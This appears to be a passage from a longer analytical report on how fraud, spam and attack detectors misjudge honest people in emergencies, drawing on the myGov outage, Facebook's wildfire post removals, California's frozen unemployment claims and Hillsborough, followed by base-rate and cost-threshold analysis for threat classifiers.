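Unlike the French cameras, systems that monitor websites, social media posts and benefit claims have operated during disasters. People converge on these systems by logging on, sharing links and applying for money. In Australia and the United States, people who did this in an emergency set off alarms or lost posts and payments because software or officials mistook them for attackers, spammers or fraudsters. Public records document well what happened to these people but contain little about how the software worked.

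### 95,000 people on myGov

On Monday 23 March 2020, Australia was about to shut non-essential businesses because of COVID-19, and the government had just announced it would double the main unemployment payment. Thousands of people who had lost their jobs tried to register through myGov, the online portal for government services. Many could not get in, and queues formed outside benefit offices around the country.

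According to Information Age, Stuart Robert, the minister for government services, told Parliament that day that myGov had averaged 6,500 users the week before and could handle 55,000 at once. At 9.40 a.m., he said, it had 95,000, nearly 15 times the usual number. This set off alarms for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many hijacked computers send a site so many requests that it fails.

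Robert told a press conference that myGov had suffered a DDoS attack. He withdrew the claim less than two hours later, according to iTnews' *Minister backflips on myGov DDoS attack claim*, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre said it had no evidence of malicious activity.

Rebecca Skinner, who headed the agency that runs myGov, later told a Senate inquiry that the agency had informed the minister, Robert, that the alarms had gone off and that "we were in an environment where DoS may have been expected" (quoted in iTnews' *Minister's myGov DDoS attack claim ruled out once and for all*). It had never told him categorically that there was an attack. Its staff investigated every such alarm, and Robert spoke before they had finished.

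His mistake is understandable. He told Parliament that government systems had come under repeated attack in the previous few weeks, so another attack would have seemed likely. Shoppers who run from a bang after a series of terrorist attacks reason in much the same way.

Skinner attributed the alarms to "the extreme demand on the system", so traffic volume probably triggered them. Someone may have set their threshold for quieter weeks, but that is a further guess.

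The false alarm did much less harm than the overload. Neither Skinner nor Robert suggested that the alarms had locked anyone out. The site failed because it had 40,000 more users than it could handle, and the alarm's main effect was to give the public a false explanation for about two hours. The alarm could have done more harm if staff had believed there was an attack and blocked traffic, because they would have been blocking unemployed people. Instead, the agency increased myGov's capacity, eventually to 300,000 users.

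### How to tell a surge from an attack

Network engineers call a sudden rush of real users a flash crowd or flash event. Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, looked for features that distinguish flash crowds from attacks. They studied server logs from two surges, one on the website of a television show that viewers could play along with and one on a site publishing the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. They compared these logs with those of password-guessing attacks and of Code Red, a computer worm that spread in 2001.

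| Feature | Surge of real users | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | Rise sharply | Rise sharply |
| Share of networks that had visited the site before | 43% and 83% | 0–14% |
| Requests per visitor | Fall, because the site slows down and people wait | Stay at a fixed rate, sometimes a very high one |
| Spread across networks | Mostly from a few large networks | Often one computer per network |
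| Files requested | A few very popular ones and many others | Usually the same one to three |

An alarm based on total requests can't tell a surge from an attack, because both raise the total. The second row is more useful, but only if the software groups visitors by network, because few of the individual visitors had been to the site before in either case. On myGov, many of the newly unemployed had probably never logged on before, but other customers of the same internet providers would have.

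Jung and colleagues suggest that an overloaded server should first drop requests from unfamiliar networks and from visitors with suspicious request rates. They acknowledge that this is unfair to people on small networks, which are less likely to have sent the server traffic before. In a disaster, those people might include customers of a small rural provider or families using the wi-fi at an emergency shelter.

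There is little evidence for the second row. The 0–14% range comes from four websites that received 28 to 192 requests each from Code Red. Code Red attacked servers with a malformed request instead of flooding them. Neither surge involved an emergency.

Later work supports some of these features. *Parametric Differences Between a Real-world Distributed Denial-of-Service Attack...* (Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues, 2011) compared a 2007 attack with traffic to the official websites during the semi-finals of the 1998 football World Cup. Each attacking address sent an average of 8,675 packets in ten minutes, while each address in the World Cup data sent 378 requests in two hours. A request can take several packets, but that probably doesn't explain a rate more than 250 times higher. New addresses kept arriving throughout the World Cup surge, whereas most of the attacking addresses appeared at the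 start.

Bhatia and colleagues also propose that attacks begin abruptly and surges build gradually as news spreads, but this is doubtful for disasters. In the Chilean election data, the surge reached half its peak within about 40 seconds. An evacuation order sent to every phone in a county could produce an even steeper rise. The researchers suspect that unpredictable surges behave differently, but they had no data on one.

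A high request rate doesn't always indicate an attacker either. Fewer than 10% of the addresses in the World Cup surge produced most of the traffic. Bhatia and colleagues think many of these were proxies, which let many people share one public address. The shelter's wi-fi would look similar.

*Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) reported that attackers were increasingly imitating the browsing of large numbers of real users. One method that Bhatia and colleagues review distinguishes attacks from surges by comparing the similarity of traffic flows, but it was only about 65% accurate.

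Requests per visitor are therefore still a good sign of a crude attack, but they are of little help in detecting an attacker who imitates a crowd. On 23 March they might have helped staff recognise sooner that the rush was genuine.

### Wildfire warnings removed as spam

During a wildfire, a volunteer passing on evacuation orders may post many links to a large Facebook group within a few minutes, though someone who does this on an ordinary day may well be a spammer.

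In 2024, The Washington Post collected more than 40 examples of emergency posts that Facebook had removed. The posts were about at least 20 fires since June and Hurricane Debby in August. The newspaper's report, which also ran in the Bend Bulletin as *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* (2024), is based on screenshots and conversations with nearly 20 people. Facebook must have removed more posts than the newspaper collected, because one Californian who ran a fire page had a screenshot showing about 30 removals in under a month.

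Lauri Hutchinson, a retired firefighter in Lake County, California, posted updates on Facebook about a fire that broke out across the lake in September. The posts disappeared, and she found out only when someone asked why she had deleted them. In a notice, Facebook accused her of seeking "likes, follows, shares or video views in a misleading way". Most of the posts that people lost contained links, often to official sources such as the state fire agency, the US Forest Service and sheriffs' departments.

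Danilla Sands, a volunteer in neighbouring Mendocino County, posted about another fire. About 30 minutes later, frightened residents began asking which areas were in danger, and her post had disappeared. Her second post stayed up, but 35 minutes had passed. Near Leadville, Colorado, Facebook repeatedly deleted the Forest Service's daily fire updates and then suspended the page that carried them.

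The Bend Bulletin reprint shows that the removals discouraged people from sharing information. Angela Oakley, a manager with the American Red Cross, stopped posting useful updates during emergencies for fear of losing her page. Oakley and about ten others said they had appealed repeatedly and never received a reply. The reprint does not link any death or injury to a missing post.

Facebook said only that it was "investigating this issue and working quickly to address it", without explaining what went wrong or confirming that software made the decisions. *Incident 796* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of failures, attributes the decisions to an "AI moderation system". That is a reasonable inference, given the scale and the standard wording of the notices.

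The emergency also may not have caused the error. The people affected said that something on Facebook had changed in June. A stricter or faulty spam rule introduced then might have removed harmless links on any subject, and people would have noticed most when the links concerned a fire. Comparing removals of emergency and ordinary posts would settle this, but only Facebook has the data.

Facebook was more open about a similar failure in March 2020. Sophos, a security company, reports that Facebook removed valid posts about the pandemic, including a link to a news story about a website that tracked the virus. A Facebook executive blamed automated systems, and the company restored the posts within about a day. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suspected that the software had gone wrong because the company had just sent its human moderators home. Facebook denied this but did not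 explain the cause.

The AI Incident Database's page on the wildfire removals has a section for similar later incidents, but it lists none. This is weak evidence that the problem stopped, because the database depends on people submitting reports.

### California's frozen unemployment claims

The largest case, in California's unemployment insurance program, combined a real wave of fraud with a false alarm that affected hundreds of thousands of people. The program has little fraud in normal times. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, puts it at probably less than 1% of claims. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State ups unemployment fraud estimate into tens of billions* gives a figure of about 6% of payments in 2019. The first figure is a share of claims and the second a share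 of money, and they may also be based on different definitions of fraud.

When California closed much of its economy in 2020, more than two million workers lost their jobs almost immediately, according to CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022), an opinion column. That spring and summer, the state regularly processed more than 400,000 new unemployment claims a week. By January 2021 the figure had fallen to about 200,000, still about five times the normal level.

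Criminals also applied for benefits, and the scale of their fraud gave officials good reason to look for more. Most of it occurred in a temporary federal programme for self-employed people, which required less proof of identity and wages than the state's own scheme. According to KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022), the state lost about $20 billion to fraud, including $810 million in claims that used the identities of some 45,000 prisoners.

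In December 2020, the Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, had a contractor check nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The contractor's software flagged 1.1 million of them. EDD stopped paying all the flagged claims without warning the claimants, who had to prove their identity through a new online service before payments would resume.

About 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office reports that the workers who filed them needed several weeks to restore their payments and received nothing in the meantime.

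ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* describes people who lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve and had gone at least a month without benefits. So many tried to verify their identity at once that the process slowed further. EDD did not begin sending notices until 6 January, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021). Both that presentation and ABC10 put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million, while the office's later report gives 1.1 million.

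These figures allow a rare estimate of how well a fraud detector performed in a crisis:

- **Precision:** at most 500,000 of the 1.1 million flags were correct, or about 45%.
- **False positive rate:** the software wrongly flagged 600,000 of at most 9.5 million legitimate claims, or at least 6%.
- **Detection rate:** unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 8.9 million unflagged claims were fraudulent.

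A precision of 45% would be excellent for a surveillance camera. It also justifies checking a claim, but not stopping someone's income before the check.

The true precision was probably lower, because some of the other 500,000 claimants may have been legitimate but failed to complete the identity check. The Legislative Analyst's Office criticises EDD for treating people who did not reply as fraudsters in its estimate of $1.3 billion lost from the state's own scheme. Some workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, while others may have given up after trying to send in documents. The office thinks the real loss from that scheme may have been as little as $100 million. In a reply published by the California State Auditor, EDD similarly described as fraudulent 1.6 million claims that it had stopped through manual identity checks.

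According to EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, about 140,000 unemployment claimants abandoned or failed the online identity check in the first nine months of 2024. The company that ran the check estimated that it had stopped only 7,028 fraudsters, equal to about 5% of that group. Fraud was much more common in 2020, so the 5% doesn't apply to that year, but the 2024 figures show that most people who abandon or fail an identity check may be honest.

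### What the fraud software looked for

In January 2021, the Legislative Analyst's Office said it was "not clear" what information the state had used to flag the claims. The best clues come from other documents. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which the privacy group EPIC filed with the US Federal Trade Commission, identifies the contractor as Pondera, a Thomson Reuters subsidiary. Documents from Washington, D.C., describe Pondera's software as issuing alerts about "anomalous behavior and conditions that warrant further review" and giving households a risk score from 0 to 100.

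EPIC's *Screening and Scoring Spotlight* lists some alerts that the software could raise about people receiving food assistance, including "excessive" changes of address, two or more households using the same internet address, and shopping 25 miles or more from home. Each might indicate fraud, but in a pandemic or after a wildfire it could also describe a family that has moved in with relatives.

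If California's software used similar rules, they could explain many of the false alarms, but that is an inference from a different benefit in another place. EPIC also wanted the regulator to act against the company, so it had a reason to pick the least flattering examples. In its 2025 report, EDD says the software now checks for risks such as a suspicious mailing address or a claimant who is in prison. The prison check is sensible, given the $810 million paid in prisoners' names.

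An expectation of widespread fraud may have made mass suspension seem reasonable. According to EPIC, Pondera's chief executive said publicly that in some states 75% of applications to federal programmes were "very likely fraud". Most of the people whose claims the software flagged in California were not fraudsters, which suggests that the 75% figure did not hold for the claims reviewed there.

### Freeze first or warn first

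The department was criticised first for being too lax, then for being too strict. Elaine Howle, a former state auditor, told CalMatters (2023) that EDD had swung like a pendulum from loose controls to freezing accounts after it discovered the fraud.

The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that EDD could instead have warned people and given them three weeks to prove their identity before it stopped paying. This would have spared many legitimate claimants, but at California's average benefit of about $330 a week, paying 500,000 fraudulent claims for three more weeks would have cost roughly $500 million, much of it probably unrecoverable. Freezing 600,000 legitimate claims for the same three weeks held back about $600 million from people who had lost their jobs.

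These are rough upper estimates, since some claims may no longer have been active and federal benefits differed from the state average. The two sums are similar, but the harms differ. The state could pay delayed benefits later, whereas money paid to a criminal gang was probably gone. But back pay doesn't undo an eviction, and the people harmed by the freeze had done nothing wrong. A warning would have been better for most of the flagged claims, with immediate suspension for those with much stronger evidence against them, such as a claimant's name on a list of prisoners.

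KPBS reports that the department's director, Nancy Farias, defended the state's checks in 2022 and credited them with stopping $120 billion in attempted fraud. If that total includes everyone who failed to respond, it is too high. Farias was right that identity theft had been widespread, but a large total doesn't show that any particular group of flagged people had committed fraud.

The state also turned away legitimate claimants through procedures that had little to do with fraud scores. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims for not answering requests for more information, mostly identity documents. At the time, each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 workers appealed, and judges overturned the decision in 78% of those cases. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate for all 3.4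 million may have been lower.

### The police control box at Hillsborough

People can make the same mistake without software. On 15 April 1989, Liverpool played Nottingham Forest at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield, England. Police opened an exit gate to relieve a dangerous crush outside, and many of the fans who entered walked down a tunnel into two fenced pens that were already overfull. Ninety-seven people died from the crush in the pens, the last of them in 2021.

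English football grounds had fences partly to keep spectators off the pitch, and police expected trouble at a match to mean disorder. Shortly before the 3 p.m. kick-off, people began climbing the fence or escaping through a small gate to the edge of the pitch. The police control box overlooked the pens and had television pictures of the ground. The interim report of Lord Justice Taylor's official inquiry, published that August, found that officers there first assumed they were seeing a pitch invasion. Police called for reinforcements, including dog handlers.

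Taylor thought a pitch invasion was unlikely at the start of a match, and even less likely once the people who had got out did not move towards the players. The officers were slow to use this evidence against their first interpretation. A police superintendent who had gone to the fence realised what was happening and ran to the referee, who stopped the match about six minutes after kick-off.

The misreading delayed the rescue but did not cause the crush. Taylor found that the main reason for the disaster was a failure of police control, including the failure to close the tunnel before opening the gate. The Hillsborough Independent Panel, which reviewed the official records, found in 2012 that up to 41 of the dead might have survived with a better emergency response. In 2016, an inquest jury concluded that police had delayed declaring a major incident and that the fans' behaviour had not contributed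 to the dangerous situation.

Officers corrected the first impression within minutes, but the match commander had falsely claimed that fans forced the gate open, and the idea that fans were to blame persisted for decades. An official who has treated victims as a threat may have reasons to keep doing so. An automated alarm could strengthen such an official's false account by appearing to confirm it independently.

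Hillsborough also weakens the argument that a human check will make an automated alarm safe. The officers in the control box could see the crowd directly, but they mistook people escaping for disorder because they had prepared for disorder. Only someone standing at the fence recognised the difference. An operator who receives a "hostile crowd" alert would have even more reason to make the same mistake.

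### How often such errors happen

Cases like these become public because a detector made a mistake, so counting them can't show how often detectors make mistakes. Correct detections seldom make the news, whether an alarm detects a real attack or a spam filter removes a fake fundraiser during a wildfire.

myGov's alarms may often have been right. Robert spoke of several real attacks in the weeks before 23 March, so the same alarms may have detected those, but nobody published a list of alarms and their causes. Facebook's 40 or more wrongly removed posts are similarly hard to interpret. If its filters removed 80 emergency-related posts during those fires, at least half of the removals were mistakes. If they removed 4 million scams and fake appeals, the mistakes that The Washington Post found were one in 100,000.

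Several reports of the same failure can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI Incident Database lists three press articles about the wildfire removals, but the second and third rely on the Post's investigation.

The amount of fraud that the software missed is unknown, even in California, where both the flagged claims and many of the errors were counted. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office, concluded that no measure completely and reliably showed the extent of unemployment fraud during the pandemic. A year later, the office estimated the national total at between $100 billion and $135 billion, a range Simon (2023) cited in testimony to Congress.

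California still uses the Thomson Reuters software. EDD credits it with preventing 5,526 fraudulent unemployment claims, worth about $19 million, in the first nine months of 2024. The department's report does not include how many legitimate claims the software flagged over the same period, which is needed to tell whether the software has improved since 2020.

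## Which base rates a threat classifier should assume in a crisis

The precision of any threat classifier depends on how common hostile cases are and on what fraction of hostile and harmless cases raise alarms. A designer who expects trouble in a crisis might assume only that hostile people become more common. The designer would then overestimate the classifier's precision at a time when it is falling.

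### How three rates determine precision

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *bd* is the share of all cases that are hostile and raise an alarm, and (1 − *b*)*f* is the share that are harmless and raise one. When hostile cases are very rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so even a small *f* can make (1 − *b*)*f* much larger than *bd*.

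Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' theorem to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Missing some intrusions lowers this share much less. At the one-in-100,000 rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them lowers it only from 66% to 58%.

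Axelsson admitted that the office's base rate was subjective, but New York's 2024 trial of weapon scanners in the subway provides real numbers. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or about 4.3%. City Limits, a local news site, reported that the scanners also found 12 knives. If the knives count as correct alarms, 12 of the 130 alarms were correct, or about 9%.

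### When harmless people start to run

In a hypothetical example, cameras record 10,000 clips, each following one person for a few seconds, and 10 of the clips show something hostile. The classifier flags 90% of the hostile clips and 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so precision is about 8%.

A disaster then doubles the number of hostile windows to 20 in 10,000 and raises the false positive rate to 30%, the share of harmless windows that showed running in the walking-speed example. The last column of the table shows what a designer would predict after correcting only the base rate.

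| | Ordinary day | Disaster | Disaster, correcting only the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile windows | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 100 | 2,994 | 100 |
| Precision | 8% | 0.6% | 15% |

Precision falls by more than nine-tenths, although the designer expects it to almost double. It would return to 8% only if hostile windows were about 29 times as common as on the ordinary day, or 292 in 10,000.

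Dividing *d* by *f* gives the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a window is hostile. The factor is 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01) on the ordinary day and 3 (0.90 ÷ 0.30) in the disaster. Because of this thirtyfold drop, a window that triggers an alarm is less likely to be hostile in the disaster, even with the base rate doubled.

Even a factor of 3 may be too high. If attackers walk while others run, and therefore trigger alarms in only 1% of their windows, about one alarm in 15,000 would be correct.

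Tests can miss this problem. Axelsson describes an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. A detector could do well on such a test and still raise false alarms when harmless people did something new.

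### What prior-shift correction does

Statisticians have a standard method for a change in base rates alone, known as a prior shift. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set it out for a classifier that gives each case a probability:

1. Divide the new base rate of hostile cases by the old one, and do the same for harmless cases.
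2. Multiply the classifier's probability of "hostile" by the hostile ratio, and its probability of "harmless" by the harmless ratio.
3. Divide both results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

In the example, an alarm on an ordinary day means an 8.3% chance of hostility. The hostile ratio is 2 and the harmless ratio is 0.999, so the two products are 0.165 and 0.917. The third step gives a 15% chance of hostility, the figure in the table's last column.

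If nobody knows the new base rate, software can estimate it from unlabelled data. It starts with the old rate, corrects the classifier's probability for each case using the current estimate, averages the results to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, the procedure estimated 14.7% on average. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true share.

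The procedure is useful if each kind of case still looks the same as before, which is often a reasonable assumption in medicine. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of software that usually finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays but finds it in 5% one January. If pneumonia and healthy lungs look the same on an X-ray in January as in August, pneumonia must have become more common. But a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy could produce the same rise without any increase in pneumonia.

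### Why the correction fails in a disaster

An explosion affects the cameras' output much as a faulty scanner would, because harmless people now look different to the software. Lipton and colleagues' method shows how large the resulting error can be. For a detector that only raises an alarm or stays silent, the share of windows that raise an alarm is *a* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*. Solving for the base rate gives:

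*b* = (*a* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

In the disaster, 30.1% of windows raise an alarm. The software still uses the 1% false positive rate from ordinary days, so it estimates the share of hostile windows as (0.301 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 33%. That is 3,300 of the 10,000 windows, when only 20 are hostile. It would then estimate the precision of its alarms at 98%, when the true figure is 0.6%. The iterative procedure of Saerens and colleagues would give the same answer for this detector.

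Automatically correcting the base rate is worse here than leaving it alone. Without the correction, a classifier would still overestimate the chance that each alarm was a real threat, but it would not estimate that a third of the crowd was hostile.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, estimate base rates by starting with the cases a classifier is most confident about and working towards the doubtful ones. Their method beat earlier ones on two standard collections of small images, but it still assumes that each class keeps its appearance. That assumption may fail in a crisis, when the people on a station concourse whom a classifier most confidently labels "hostile" might be the fastest runners.

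Two papers relax the assumption of a pure prior shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider it too simple for many tasks, and extends the procedure of Saerens and colleagues to some cases in which the observations change as well. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides each class into subclasses and assumes that only their shares change. This suits a station better, because some harmless people already run for trains and many more run in a disaster. But if attackers and passengers run in the same way, the footage can't show which group has grown.

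*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a closely related limit. When the base rates and the appearance of the classes can both change, unlabelled data do not constrain how probable each class is for a given observation. Without labels or a further assumption, no method can guarantee useful and reliable results for every class. For example, two disasters could produce identical footage even if one had a single attacker among the runners and the other had none.

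Labels for the harmless majority are fairly easy to get. Everyone in an evacuation drill is harmless, so the share of windows that raise an alarm is the false positive rate. Volunteers who know they are safe may run less than a frightened crowd, but even a rough figure from a drill would be better than the 1% from ordinary days. Organisers can't measure the detection rate in a drill unless some volunteers act as attackers, and then the result depends on how the organisers think attackers behave.

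### Separate rates for ordinary and crisis conditions

A better model keeps two sets of rates, one for ordinary conditions and one for crisis conditions, and uses signals from outside the detector to decide how much weight each deserves. Let *c* be the chance that crisis conditions hold, judging by signals such as an evacuation order, a fire alarm or a call from staff. With the subscript 0 for ordinary conditions and 1 for a crisis, the chance that an alarm is correct is:

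[(1 − *c*)*b*₀*d*₀ + *cb*₁*d*₁] ÷ [(1 − *c*)*a*₀ + *ca*₁]

The top is the chance of a correct alarm, averaged over the two conditions. The bottom is the chance of any alarm, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the shares of windows that raise one. With the rates from the example, the results are:

| Chance of crisis conditions (*c*) | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
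| 50% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

Alarms about individuals become less reliable as a crisis becomes more likely, and most of that drop happens while the chance of a crisis is still low. A crisis produces about 28 times as many alarms per window as an ordinary period, so even a 10% chance of a crisis accounts for about three-quarters of the expected alarms. An operator should therefore start to doubt alarms about individuals well before being sure that something has happened.

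To estimate *c*, the designer needs to know how often each signal occurs during a crisis and at other times. In another invented example, crisis conditions hold in one five-minute period in 10,000. The fire alarm sounds in 80% of those periods and in 0.1% of the others, mostly because of faults and tests. When it sounds, *c* is about 7%. If an employee then phones to report people leaving, and such calls are 50 times as common in a crisis, *c* rises to 80%. This assumes that the two signals are independent apart from the crisis itself, which would be wrong if the employee was only reacting to the alarm.

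The value of *c* depends on whether people have changed their behaviour, even if the danger isn't real. In one incident that Barr and colleagues collected, a false fire alarm led a crowd to run at London's Liverpool Street station in December 2015. That would affect a speed detector as much as a crowd running from a real fire.

Using only two conditions is also a simplification. Running was much rarer in the evacuation videos with an alarm sounding, so the false positive rate is probably much lower after a fire bell than after a loud bang. A station with enough drills and incidents could keep a separate rate for each.

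When a detector flags 30% of a crowd, the alarms can count as evidence of a crisis, because attackers can't plausibly make up that much of the crowd. But the cause can't be determined from the alarms alone, so the model still needs signals from other sources.

### A crowd fleeing an attack and an attacker in the crowd

When a crowd runs, a threat classifier should distinguish the chance that the crowd is fleeing an attack from the chance that a given runner is the attacker, because the first can be hundreds of times higher.

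The probability that a running crowd is fleeing an attack is the number of attacks that make crowds run, divided by the total number of attacks and false alarms that make crowds run. Britain has some figures for both. Barr and colleagues counted 26 false alarms with running over ten years, an average of 2.6 a year. Twenty of them were in 2017–2019, an average of 6.7 a year for that period.

The best official figure for attacks comes from the security minister, Dan Jarvis. He told Parliament in May 2025 that there had been fifteen terrorist attacks since 2017. Jarvis (2025) corrected this to sixteen in *Correction of Hansard*, which is about 1.9 a year.

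| | False alarms at 2.6 a year | False alarms at 6.7 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack makes a crowd run | 42% | 22% |
| Half of the attacks do | 27% | 13% |

The chance that a running crowd in Britain was fleeing a terrorist attack may have been between one in eight and two in five, so false alarms outnumber attacks even at the high end. *Perceived Threats and 'Stampedes'* (Drury, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes most crowd flights associated with terrorism as false alarms.

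The range is only a rough guide, and the true figure could lie outside it. To narrow it, researchers would need:

- counts of attacks and false alarms for the same years and places
- the number of attacks in which a crowd ran, since some happen where there is no crowd
- false alarms that no journalist reported, which would lower the chance of an attack
- attacks that are not terrorism, such as the two knife fights in the false-alarm list, which would raise it if the operator wants to know about any violence

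The count also depends on definitions. CST, a charity that works to protect British Jews, notes that people disagree about what counts as a terrorist attack, and that the police and security service don't publish a list of foiled plots. Foiled plots matter less here because they rarely cause crowds to flee.

The United States has better data on attacks than on false alarms. The FBI's yearly list included 34 active shooter incidents in 2025, up from 24 in 2024, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a summary for water utilities. Riedman, in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, objects that the list omits an attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis that August. For American false alarms, *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats* gives only "dozens" over the 2010s.

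The chance that a given runner is the attacker is far smaller than the chance that the crowd is fleeing an attack. It equals that chance multiplied by the expected number of attackers among the runners, divided by the number of runners. According to Radio Big Boy's *FBI Reports 42% Rise in Active Shooter Incidents in 2025* (2026), one man acted alone in each of the 34 American incidents. If 500 people are running, the chance of an attack is one in four, and the lone attacker always runs with the crowd, then each runner has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the attacker. Even if an attack is certain, the chance is only 1 in 500.

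When people run, it therefore makes sense to look for an attack, but their running is very weak grounds for suspecting any one of them. Official British advice, which Barr and colleagues quote, also treats a large crowd moving in one direction as a common first sign of an attack. If a classifier applied this sensible advice but treated the probability of an attack as the probability that each person in the crowd is an attacker, it would falsely accuse hundreds of people.

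### Starting assumptions for five kinds of behaviour

A designer with no local data still has to assume some base rates. The values below are judgements based on the field studies, footage, crime records and documented failures. Data from a local drill or count should replace them as soon as it is available.

| Behaviour in a crisis | What to expect of harmless people | How common to assume hostility is | Support |
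|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 20–30% run soon after a visible threat, fewer after an alarm bell | One attacker at most in the crowd, so no more than 1 in 500 among 500 runners | Fair that nearly all are harmless; weak for 20–30%, which comes mainly from one train carriage |
| Gathering | Many wait, watch, queue or search for relatives, sometimes for hours | The local rate on ordinary days | Good on people's reasons; no counts |
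| Forced entry | Rescuers, owners and people who need essentials | For burglary, from a third below the local rate to three times it | Fair over weeks and months; none for the first hours |
| Carrying people or goods | People carry the injured, their belongings and supplies | For carrying people, close to zero; for goods, unknown | Good that neighbours rescue one another; only guesses about goods |
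| Message surges | Most are real users after an official announcement | For network attacks, the recent local rate; for fraud, possibly many times the usual rate | Weak: a few cases, mostly without counts of correct alarms |

Running and forced entry need different kinds of base rate. For running, the number of attackers is roughly fixed, so the base rate falls as the crowd grows. Using a fixed percentage at a station would imply ten times as many attackers in a crowd of 5,000 as in one of 500.

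The base rate for forced entry depends on what the designer counts as hostile. Burglary tripled in Houston after an evacuation and fell in Chile after an earthquake, so the right rate depends partly on whether people have left their homes. These rates don't measure violence, and using them as if they did would send armed officers to grocery thefts.

Message surges are the best argument against assuming everyone in a crisis means well. The rush to myGov was genuine, but up to 45% of the unemployment claims that California's contractor flagged may have been fraudulent. An office that pays out money should expect fraud to rise in a crisis and its old warning signs to match many more honest people.

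### Setting thresholds from the costs of mistakes

The probability that an alarm is correct doesn't by itself say what to do. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability, *M* the harm from failing to respond to a real case, and *F* the harm from responding to a harmless one. Responding is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

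Each response has a different threshold, so a single "threat" alarm can't work for all of them. A system needs at least two outputs, one for "people need help" and one for "hostile act".

The response to "people need help" might be to send a member of staff with a first-aid kit. If leaving an injured person without help is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary trip, the threshold is about a 1% chance that someone is injured. A running crowd easily passes that threshold. Someone was injured in 10 of the 26 British false alarms with running (38%), although none was a terrorist attack. In six of the 10, the original incident, such as a car crash or a small explosion, injured a total of 47 people. In the other four, people were hurt while fleeing.

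The response to a "hostile act" alarm might be to send armed police. If failing to send them to a real attack is 20 times as bad as sending them to a harmless person, the threshold for sending them is about a 4.8% chance that the alarm is correct. An alarm on the ordinary day in the example meets that threshold, with an 8% chance of being correct, but an alarm in the disaster has only a 0.6% chance.

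To lift a disaster alarm above that threshold, the operator would need further evidence at least eight times as common among attackers as among harmless people in the same disaster. A clear view of a knife might be enough, but a second camera showing the same person running would not be, because harmless people who run past one camera usually run past the next.

This helps because nobody knows the true base rate in a crisis. With the error rates in the example, the probability that an alarm is correct stays below the 4.8% threshold unless more than about 164 in 10,000 windows are hostile. The decision is the same whether the true number is 2, 20 or 100. The designer needs to know only that the base rate is below 1.6%, which seems a safe assumption for nearly any large crowd.

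The false positive rate deserves more of the effort. If a better detector cut it from 30% to 3% in a disaster, with the same 20 hostile windows and a 90% detection rate, precision would rise to about 6% and an alarm would pass the threshold.

For cases where base rates can't be estimated at all, Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which chooses the decision rule that would be best under the least favourable base rates. This is cautious in theory, but unless someone limits the range, the least favourable rate could be one at which a large share of the crowd is hostile. Checking the decision across a plausible range of base rates is safer.

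Staff time is another limit. Checking a camera takes so little effort that the cost formula would justify checking all 3,012 alarms in the disaster, but at ten seconds each, that would take one person more than eight hours. The "people need help" output should therefore give one alert for a whole area instead of one for every runner.

Staff may also stop believing the system. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and other plants suggesting that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. With the rates in the example, far more than half of a threat classifier's alarms would be false, even on an ordinary day. Each "hostile act" alert would have to state plainly how likely it is to be correct, so that operators know most of them are false.

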